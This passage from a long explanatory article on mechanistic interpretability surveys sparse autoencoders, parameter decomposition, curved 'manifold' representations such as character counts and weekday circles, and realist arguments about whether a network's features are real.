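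Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts. The number of neurons involved also seems to grow with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many active neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions almost unchanged, though they make up a smaller share of the total. This measurement covers predictions in general rather than recall of facts, but it makes a list of a dozen neurons less likely to account for a large model's answer. Such a list can still correctly identify some of the contributions, as "promotes the word John" does, even if those neurons are not where the model stores the fact.

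## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A neuron that promotes "John" as the name of both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel author plays a small part in several tasks. Researchers who want components with a single function often look for directions in activation space instead, and their main tool since 2023 has been the *sparse autoencoder*. It learns a large dictionary of directions and expresses each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Many of these directions are easy to label, but that doesn't mean the model computes with them.

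### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model they are studying. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a long list of coefficients *f*, one for each dictionary entry, with nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its coefficient and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, $\hat{x}$. Leaving out an extra term that some versions need, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the training loss as

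$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using too much of the dictionary, and λ sets its weight. In the original version, *S* is the sum of the coefficients. The newer TopK version has no penalty. It keeps the *k* largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose that a model represents "blue" with one neuron and "square" with another, so its activation vector for a blue square is (1, 1). The dictionary has entries for blue, (1, 0), for square, (0, 1), and for blue square, (0.71, 0.71). With λ = 0.1, the loss depends on which entries the autoencoder uses:

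| Entries used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × blue | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 × blue + 1 × square | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.41 × blue square | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Real dictionaries are much larger. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have 768 numbers, and Leask and colleagues used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for them. Around 40 entries were typically active at once. To label an entry, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common. They now usually have a language model do this.

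### The strong feature hypothesis

Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check its safety, for example by confirming that it will never lie. As Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out, citing the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, this seems to presuppose that a network has one objective decomposition into features. Smith calls the underlying view the *strong feature hypothesis* and thinks it is probably false. It combines three claims:

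- **Features are linear.** The network represents things as directions in activation space.
- **Features are interpretable.** Each direction stands for something that a person can understand on its own.
- **Features are all there is.** Everything the network computes consists of operations on these directions.

These claims are independent. Researchers have good evidence of many linear features, although some quantities, such as the days of the week, seem to lie along a curve rather than a single direction.

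The second claim could fail even if the other two were true. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might represent the counter as its own direction. But the counter wouldn't correspond to anything in the text, so nobody could label it by reading the passages that activate it. To label it, someone would have to know what program the network was running.

Smith's argument against the third claim borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program such as AlphaZero may choose a move because a search through many possible continuations favoured it, without storing the reason anywhere. Its knowledge that the move is better is *tacit*, meaning that the program acts on it without containing a statement of it. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because even if the program has an internal picture of the board, something still has to use that picture to choose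 a move, and it can't always do so by consulting another picture.

AlphaZero's search is ordinary code outside its neural network, so the example doesn't show that language models have tacit knowledge of this kind. But it undermines the plan to check a model's safety by examining a list of its features. A model could pursue a goal through many separate habits without representing the goal along any direction, in which case even a complete list of its features would not include the goal.

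### Larger dictionaries

If a network had a definitive set of features, we might expect a large enough dictionary to find it. Leask and colleagues call such features *canonical*, meaning unique, complete and indivisible. They looked for such features by comparing dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 small.

They first copied entries one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If an entry improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary lacked some of the information it carries. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now included twice. Whether an entry helped depended mostly on its *cosine similarity* to the entries already in the smaller dictionary, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Entries with a similarity below 0.7 to all of them tended to improve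 the reconstruction.

An entry for the phrase "make sure" appeared in a dictionary of 1,536 entries but not in one of 768. The smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 on other text to 3.29 on text that activated this entry, while the larger dictionary's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and the researchers found 656 other entries in the larger dictionary that had no close counterpart in the smaller one.

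Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because many of their entries can be divided. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a 49,152-entry dictionary to describe each entry as a sum of a few more basic ones. The entry for Albert Einstein became a sum of entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the entries in ordinary dictionaries of a similar size. But they explained only 55% of the variation among the original directions, so they probably miss some of what the Einstein entry represents.

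A larger dictionary may also *split* a broad entry into narrower ones. In an example that Leask and colleagues cite, an entry for base64, a way of writing computer files as text, became three entries, including one for letters and one for digits. This is fairly harmless, since a broad description and a narrow one can both be true. Entries that combine features, such as "blue square" in the example above, are a more serious problem. A model that represents three colours and three shapes separately has six features, but training would favour a dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, because this can lower the penalty even though the model doesn't use the combinations.

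### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose kept the size fixed and changed only the *seed*, which determines an autoencoder's random starting weights. They trained nine autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Since the entries have no natural order, an algorithm paired entries from different autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

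The first two autoencoders compared shared only 42% of their entries. Across all nine, about 35% of an autoencoder's entries appeared in none of the others. On the larger model Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 entries each, trained from different seeds, shared only 30%.

Many of the unshared entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its counterpart in a dictionary trained with another seed was almost unrelated. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

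Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on a layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each entry reappeared across runs. About 52% of entries were *stable*, with a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% were *unstable*, with a match in at most 5%. This is more overlap than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries were half the size, and Paulo and Belrose had already reported that smaller dictionaries overlap more. In addition, Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions.

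Removing stable entries damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable entries are active less often. Unstable entries also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Substrings appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable entries. Training on ten times as much data reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

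But Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the unstable entries weren't just noise, because different runs often describe the same region of activation space using different axes, as if one surveyor measured positions north and east and another measured them north-east and north-west. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time. Individual directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found similar planes.

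The pattern was similar in GPT-2, where the main directions covered by the unstable entries in one run also accounted well for the unstable entries in another. The region they cover has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, which is too large to show much about what any one entry represents. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that some unstable entries may have other causes.

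### Random networks and random dictionaries

An autoencoder can also find convincing entries in an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 entries from each autoencoder's dictionary, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted which words activated the entries. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

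Even a network with random weights starts from the same vector each time it reads a given word, which helps explain why an autoencoder can find a feature for "trainers" or "papers" in it. Such a label may accurately describe the random network's activations, but it doesn't describe anything learned in training.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, later layers had entries that responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. In random networks, entries at every layer mostly responded to one word or a few. A high score is therefore better evidence of something learned when the entry covers many words with a shared meaning than when it covers a single word.

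In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model, Gemma-2-2B, but randomised the autoencoder's dictionary and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. This version explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a normal autoencoder, and its descriptions scored 0.88 instead of 0.90. It also did at least as well as the normal autoencoder on a test that required changing one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people speak there.

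The dictionary was less random than these numbers make it sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any given feature at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the autoencoder could still have learned a great deal.

The version with completely fixed directions is a fairer test, and it did worse. It explained 58% of the variance and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the normal autoencoder. But it matched the normal autoencoder in at least one setting, with an accuracy of 0.70, on a test of whether a single entry can identify a concept. With 73,728 random directions to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept. The learned directions do matter, but a dictionary can score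 well on these tests merely because it is big.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested explained 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general.

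Reappearance across seeds is a better test than description scores of whether an entry reflects the model's training. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of entries that reappeared fell sharply, even though the entries' descriptions could still score highly.

### Features that steer and features that recur

The best evidence for dictionary entries comes from interventions. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified it, the model started bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers label entries mainly from the text that activates them, so the effect on the model's output is a further test of the label. But steering results are weaker evidence of how a model normally works, especially when the experimenter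 pushes the activation far beyond its usual range.

Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Junxuan Wang and others that found corresponding entries in language models with different architectures. This would be surprising if entries depended only on an autoencoder's starting weights. But models that process the same language might share single-word entries even without training, so recurrence is more convincing for abstract entries. Matches can also arise because the autoencoders started from the same seed. According to Paulo and Belrose, all the autoencoders did so in one study that matched entries between layers of Gemma 2.

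A property of a dictionary belongs to the network if it survives changes to the autoencoder and disappears when the network's weights are random. The number of entries and how finely they divide a topic don't meet the first condition, because they change with the size of the dictionary. Good descriptions of entries may not meet the second, because they can persist when the weights are random. Directions that recur across training seeds do well on both, but recurrence isn't quite enough, because every run uses the same kind of penalty. If that penalty favours "blue square" over separate entries for "blue" and "square", every run may find "blue square".

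Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of entries were stable when an autoencoder used the original penalty on the sum of the coefficients, compared with 52% for TopK with about the same number of active entries. Both were trained on the same network, so the extra stability came from the method. The autoencoder with the penalty also explained less of the variance (83% instead of 89%).

The claims that most clearly describe the network are therefore those about regions of activation space and about dictionary entries that persist across both seeds and methods. The particular axes within a region, and the choice between one combined entry and two simpler ones, should usually be attributed to the autoencoder until an intervention shows which axes or entries the model uses.

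### Features that don't fit into one dictionary

There may be no correct dictionary for a sparse autoencoder to find. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who works on the alternative described below, argues that the features a model computes with can all be linear and interpretable without adding up to its activations.

Suppose a model represents a bear with the activation vector (0.8, 0.6), where the first number is its size and the second its furriness. One circuit reads the activation along the bear direction to retrieve facts about bears. Another reads only the furriness, to predict whether someone with allergies will sneeze. Other circuits read the size, so the model uses all three features. But a dictionary can write the vector either as 1 × bear or as 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness. Using all three features with these coefficients gives (1.6, 1.2), twice the original vector.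 Halving every coefficient corrects the total, but then no coefficient equals the number a circuit reads.

Listing only attributes or only animals as the features makes some circuits look simple and others look complicated. If attributes such as size and furriness are the features and "bear" is just a combination of them, a circuit that looks up facts about bears would appear to have a separate input for each attribute. This matters little with two attributes, but with 50 attributes and 1,000 animals, the circuit would appear to have 50 inputs. If we listed only the animals, the allergy circuit would appear to have a connection to every furry animal. Bushnaq's example is hypothetical, but it shows that finding linear features, however many, isn't evidence that a single dictionary describes the layer.

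### Decomposing the weights instead

One alternative is to decompose a network's weights, since they determine the directions that its circuits read and write. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced this approach, called *parameter decomposition*, on the grounds that training builds a network's mechanisms into its weights. The first version needed a lot of compute because each part was as large as the whole network.

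*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the compute needed for parameter decomposition by splitting each weight matrix into pieces of the form $uv^\top$. Each piece reads the activation along one direction, $v$, and writes its output along another, $u$. In the example above, one piece could read "bear" and another "furriness", because the pieces have to add up to the weights, not to the activations.

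The method looks for pieces such that as few as possible are needed for any given input. For each input, it estimates every piece's importance, *g*, between 0 and 1, and multiplies the piece by

$$m = g + (1 - g)r,$$

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0.4 ends up somewhere between 40% and 100%, and one with an importance of 0 can end up anywhere from absent to full strength. Training penalises both high importance and any change in the network's output. A piece can therefore count as unimportant only if removing it, wholly or partly and in combination with other unimportant pieces, makes little difference.

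This should prevent the splitting seen in autoencoders. Suppose one piece of the weights handles base64 text, and we try to replace it with separate pieces for letters and digits. Two full-strength copies of the original piece would add up to twice the original weights. Halving their strength would correct the sum, but the network would then need both copies for every letter and every digit, so the split would gain nothing. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on toy networks with known mechanisms, including one with superposition, and it recovered those mechanisms.

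In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then applied a stronger version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. They searched for the combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal did the most damage, rather than relying on random removals, and trained the decomposition to withstand losing those combinations. This requirement is demanding, since a similar search for failures exposed the largest gaps in GPT-2's name circuit.

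The resulting pieces were about as easy to interpret as the entries found by comparable activation-based methods and showed less splitting. In the attention layers, pieces typically spanned several heads, including those that attend to the previous token. The researchers also used the pieces to trace how the model chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets. As a proof of concept, they edited some weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

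An edit like this is a more direct test than steering because it changes the weights that do the computation rather than altering an activation from outside. But the fact-editing experiments showed that an edit can succeed even when it is made in the wrong place. The robustness to deliberately chosen removals is stronger evidence because it limits what the rest of the network can be doing on the same input.

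Parameter decomposition still depends on researchers' choices. Using fewer pieces usually makes the reproduced output less accurate, and researchers decide how to balance the two. Bushnaq and colleagues also assume that a network doesn't use all of its mechanisms equally on every input. They call pieces that meet all their criteria strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but add that one must first accept that "such mechanisms can be said to exist in non-toy networks". The method does at least test that assumption, because if a network used most of its weights for everything, no small set of pieces could reproduce its output with the rest removed.

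## Counting characters along a curve

A description that splits a network into too many pieces can be accurate but longer than necessary. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found an example of this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to end a line of text. They described the same activations first as a list of separate features and then as a single curve.

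### Does the next word fit?

Old emails, court rulings and source code often have a line break every 80 characters or so, and a model that predicts such text has to predict the breaks. A person can see that a line is nearly full, but the model only receives tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, subtract to find the space left, and compare that with the length of the next word.

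In the main example, the line width is 50 characters, and the current line is 42 characters long after the word "called". If the next word is "tin", it fits, bringing the line to 46 characters. If it is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so Claude should break the line first. Gurnee and colleagues made more examples by removing the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapping it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude usually put the breaks in the right places.

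### Ten features or one curve

The researchers began with a dictionary of ten million features, which they had trained by a method related to the sparse autoencoder. Ten of the features tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. Most counts activated two of these features at once, and the ranges grew wider towards the end of the line. Neuroscientists have found something similar in mice, whose "place cells" each fire in one part of their surroundings.

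The overlapping ranges suggested that the features might be sampling something continuous. The researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages lie in order along a twisting curve, called a *manifold*. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

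A straight line would be a poor way to store the count, even though a linear readout predicts the count very well (it explains 98.5% of the variance). Fitting 150 distinguishable values on a straight line would take very long vectors for the high counts. It would also make the count hard to compare with the line width, because the dot product of two vectors on the same straight line just multiplies their lengths. For any given width, the product would keep growing with the count and would not mark the point where the two nearly match.

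### A count from 1 to 12

A small example shows how both descriptions can be right. The counts 1 to 12 lie on a circle like the numbers on a clock, with 12 at (0, 1) and 3 at (1, 0). Four detectors point towards 3, 6, 9 and 12. Each takes the dot product of the activation vector with its direction and applies the ReLU, so it outputs 1 at its number, 0.87 one step away, 0.5 two steps away and 0 everywhere else. The detector at 3 is active from 1 to 5, and the detector at 6 is active from 4 to 8.

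A count of 4 lies at (0.87, −0.5). The detectors at 3 and 6 read 0.87 and 0.5, and 0.87 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, −1) equals the original vector. The four readings therefore carry the same information as the position on the circle.

The difference appears when the network has to use the count. Suppose the line width lies on a circle of the same kind, and the network needs a signal when two characters are left. In geometric terms, it turns the count forward by two steps, or 60 degrees, and takes the dot product with the width. The result is 1 when the count is two short of the width and lower otherwise. Describing the same operation with detectors takes 16 connections:

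| | Width 3 | Width 6 | Width 9 | Width 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count 3 | 0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Count 6 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| Count 9 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Count 12 | 0.87 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 |

With a width of 9 and a count of 7, the count detectors at 6 and 9 read 0.87 and 0.5, and the width detector at 9 reads 1. The connections give 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the same as the rotation. Every entry in the table is correct, but every row contains the same four numbers, shifted by one place, a pattern the rotation describes just once.

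### Turning one curve against another

Claude seems to use a version of this rotation. Each newline token encodes the width of the line it ends, on a curve much like the one for the character count. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they call *boundary heads*, that compare the current character count with this width. These heads form the query from the current token's count and the key from the newline's width.

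In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its query and key weights, the similarity peaks at almost 1, where the count is slightly below the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is almost full, whatever the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

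One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters are left. In the clock example, a head tuned to two characters left gives 0.87 both when one character is left and when three are. A second head tuned to five characters left distinguishes these cases, giving −0.5 for one and 0.5 for three. One of Claude's boundary heads gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, and other heads with different offsets distinguish the two. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted from the geometry that there would be more.

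In the last step, Claude compares the number of characters left with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular directions. If we plot one against the other, the words that fit are on one side of a straight line and the words that don't are on the other. The researchers fitted such a boundary to average activations and tried it on real text. Given one position where a line break came next and one where it didn't, the boundary ranked the two correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Claude's uncertainty about the next word.

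Several heads do the counting together. Five heads in the first layer each make a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the last newline and adjust it for token length. Each head's output runs almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. These five heads explain 93% of the variance in the count, and 11 heads across the first two layers explain 97%.

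### Changing the count and fooling the heads

To test whether Claude uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer. Predictions got much worse when the next token was a newline, but hardly changed otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the averages for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether Claude broke the line. The replacement is the more specific test because it shows that different positions on the curve have different effects, but they report it for only one prompt.

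Their most inventive test changed only the input text. They noticed that some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, also attend to the characters "@@". These mark the start of a section in files that list changes to code, where a count might reasonably restart. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had previously had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly code or punctuation, and strings that drew more attention from the heads tended to disrupt it more.

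An accurate model needs this kind of success on new cases. It supports the claim about which heads do the counting, but it can't show that the curve is a better description than the ten features, because both involve the same heads.

### Do other models have the curve?

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on public models. In Llama 3.1 8B, three directions captured 97% of the variation among the average activations, and the averages formed a helix. The largest GPT-2 got 20% of the line breaks right, while the much smaller Pythia-410M got 64%, so training data matters more than model size.

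The helix made one full turn in about 155 characters, and T-Tech had wrapped all the text at 150. The match might mean that the models adapt the curve to the line width, or that the shape partly reflects the range of counts included in the averages. Testing several widths would help to decide between these explanations.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports a similar arrangement in Llama 3.1 70B. Three attention heads compare the current position with a target length, such as the ten words in a request for a ten-word sentence. The positions and target lengths lie on similar curves, which line up where the two are equal. The researchers gave the model two strings of 30 to 50 random characters, but replaced the activations at the ends of these strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then wrote a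 third string, which usually ended near the shorter length. The same heads were also active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. The geometry is less likely to be a quirk of one analysis, since a different model solves different tasks this way.

### Circles of weekdays and months

Researchers had found curved representations in language models before. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, showed that several models place the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles. They defined a feature as *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. By this definition, a circle can be a single two-dimensional feature.

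They also tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as which day is two days after Monday, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Moving the representation of the starting day to another point on its circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector for that day. GPT-2 has these circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about what guessing would give.

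*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same neurons that it uses for other sums, and only then converts 14 to February. Small networks trained on modular addition instead add by moving round a circle. If Llama did this with months, sums of 3 and 15 would both be March. But when the researchers patched activations from such questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave different numbers for the two. This is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, because the circle stores the input and they changed the starting day or month before the model had done the sum elsewhere.

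The stretches between the days are also doubtful. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) argues that distances along such a curve match distances between the model's outputs, so that moving along it changes behaviour smoothly. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that this smoothness depends on the layer. When they moved the activation round the weekday circle near the end of Llama 3.1 8B, the output changed fairly smoothly, but in an early layer it hardly changed near each day and then changed quickly between days.

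Engels and colleagues suggested that the gaps between days might represent the time of day, since "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times caused shifts of at most 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and that phrases about the weather caused shifts about as large as clock times did. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by about a minute at most, while an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Seven separate states therefore describe weekdays better than a continuous ring does.

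Character counts are a better candidate for a continuous description. They are whole numbers, but there are many of them, and counts read from Claude's early layers are typically off by about five characters, so neighbouring counts are hard to tell apart. The smooth curve is still an idealisation, because the data consist of 150 averages and the researchers added the line connecting them.

### Training a model towards the ideal shape

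In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this idealisation by training Llama 3.1 8B to represent character counts in a shape closer to a perfect helix. They did not reward the model for correct line breaks, and they compared the result with ordinary training on line breaks.

| Model | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
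| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained towards the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |
| Original, with the helix patched in from either trained model | – | 12.9 |

Training towards the helix nearly halved the error, so the helix is a useful target and probably has something to do with the task. But the other rows are evidence against the simplest explanation, that a cleaner helix gives a better count. Ordinary training reduced the error further while barely changing the helix, and copying the cleaner helix into the original model helped very little, so the helix's neatness isn't what limits the model's accuracy. Todd and colleagues conclude that their training also improved something outside the directions it targeted.

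### Are the ten features wrong, or just long-winded?

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two views of the same object. They think the features may give a true description of the computation, but that anyone who stops there is left with a needlessly complicated understanding of it, which they call a "complexity tax". The features were still essential to the discovery. The researchers first tried to do without them and made little progress, partly because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

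The ten features are more consistent across dictionaries than many dictionary entries are. Dictionaries of three sizes divided the count into very similar ranges, perhaps because the start of the line gives the ranges a fixed starting point. The clock has no such point, so detectors at 1, 4, 7 and 10 would work as well as those at 3, 6, 9 and 12. Some features did split in Claude too, responding to the same counts only on long lines or only near the end of a line.

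In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that dictionaries trained from different seeds differ partly because a curve can be divided in different ways. They found that real dictionaries often split some stretches of a curve too finely and cover others several times over. They also caution that the word "manifold" is partly convention and "partly hope".

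A list of features leaves out which combinations of them can occur. At a count of 4, the clock's detectors read 0.87 and 0.5. An experimenter who forces the second reading up to 1 produces the vector (0.87, −1), which lies outside the circle and corresponds to no count. Bhalla and colleagues think this is why steering a model with one feature at a time often works badly. The curve also supports predictions for untested line widths, because the same rotation should work for all of them, whereas a list of connections has to be extended for each new range.

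The ten features therefore describe Claude correctly but at greater length. They become misleading if someone treats them as ten independent switches. For weekdays, the continuous description is shorter but could mislead, because it implies meaningful states between the days and Gupta and colleagues couldn't find any.

### Is the geometric account still mechanistic?

A curve is the set of states that a part of a network can be in, not a part itself, just as the circle traced by the tip of a clock's hand is not one of the clock's components. Someone who only plots average activations and finds a helix has described a representation, not a mechanism. The weekday circle shows how easily one can guess the wrong computation from a shape.

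In the account of line breaking, the parts are attention heads and the subspaces they read from and write to. The heads add up token lengths, rotate the count and compare it with the line width. The order of the layers and the different offsets of the boundary heads organise these activities. This meets the definition of a mechanism, even though the count is spread over many neurons and many heads build it together. It also meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model's variables and dependencies match real ones, if a subspace can count as a component.

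This account of the mechanism is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how Claude settles on one width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens. They think the flat boundary only partly explains the final decision.

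## Arguments that the parts are real and arguments that they depend on the question

Gurnee and colleagues could describe Claude's representation of character count as ten features or as one curve, and neither description was wrong. Philosophers and researchers disagree about what such cases mean. Some think a network has parts of its own, which a description either captures or misses. Others think that what counts as a part depends on what someone wants to explain. Some also doubt that the parts represent anything in the world.

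### Explanations waiting inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a strongly realist position. They argue that a network can only do well on new data if it has picked up regularities from its training data, and that the structure it forms in the process already amounts to an explanation of its behaviour. They call the ideal explanation in terms of these learned structures the *ur-explanation*. A researcher's explanation is *explanatorily faithful* if it correctly gives the network's activations at each layer, not only its outputs.

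They also require explanations to be *ontic*, meaning that an explanation must refer to real things. Suppose someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the ether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This describes a chain of causes, but it fails as an ontic explanation because there is no ether.

To show that features aren't like the ether, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the *no-miracles argument*, which Hilary Putnam made famous as a defence of scientific realism. Scientific theories make accurate new predictions, and this would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. They are therefore probably close to the truth, and the things they name, such as electrons, probably exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the argument twice:

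1. Networks predict new cases extremely well. This would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to things in the world, so they contain representations, and there is an ur-explanation to find.
2. Suppose a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations are representations. This would be another miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation, so it is probably close.

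The second step uses three conditions for a representation from Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and an experimenter must be able to patch in other activations that make the network treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it.

### How surprising is success?

The first step supports the claim that something inside the network tracks something in the data, but it doesn't show what, so it establishes less than it seems to. Wildlife photographs often have blurry backgrounds, so a network could recognise many photographs of eagles by the blur. Its success wouldn't be a miracle, because the blur is a real regularity, but it wouldn't be evidence that the network represents beaks or feathers.

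The second step depends on how many explanations researchers could have tried. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, only one is right, and each wrong one has a 5% chance of passing the test. About 50 wrong explanations will pass along with the right one, so an explanation that passes has only about a 2% chance of being right. If each wrong one had a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, that chance would be about 91%. A weak test can let through a very large number of candidates, as with the small XOR network that had more than 45,000 interpretations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a version of the argument that avoids this base-rate mistake, and they concede that the significance levels researchers use in practice may be much too weak.

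People who think the parts are real can best reply by pointing to explanations that have passed many different tests, such as the account of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues. Given those tests, it would be very surprising if the network didn't use the five frequencies the account identifies. But the evidence for the frequencies doesn't settle whether attention or the ReLU does the multiplying, and researchers still disagree about that.

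The history of the ether suggests the same caution. In the nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel's theory of light as waves in the ether correctly predicted a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. Physicists later dropped the ether but continued to describe light as waves. A successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that were needed to make it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the ur-explanation is unique. This doesn't follow from either step, because several different descriptions can be close to the truth. They soften the claim by accepting that, although the network fixes what there is to explain, the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to use it for. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept less precision than someone who wants a guarantee about its behaviour.

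### Could people understand the explanation?

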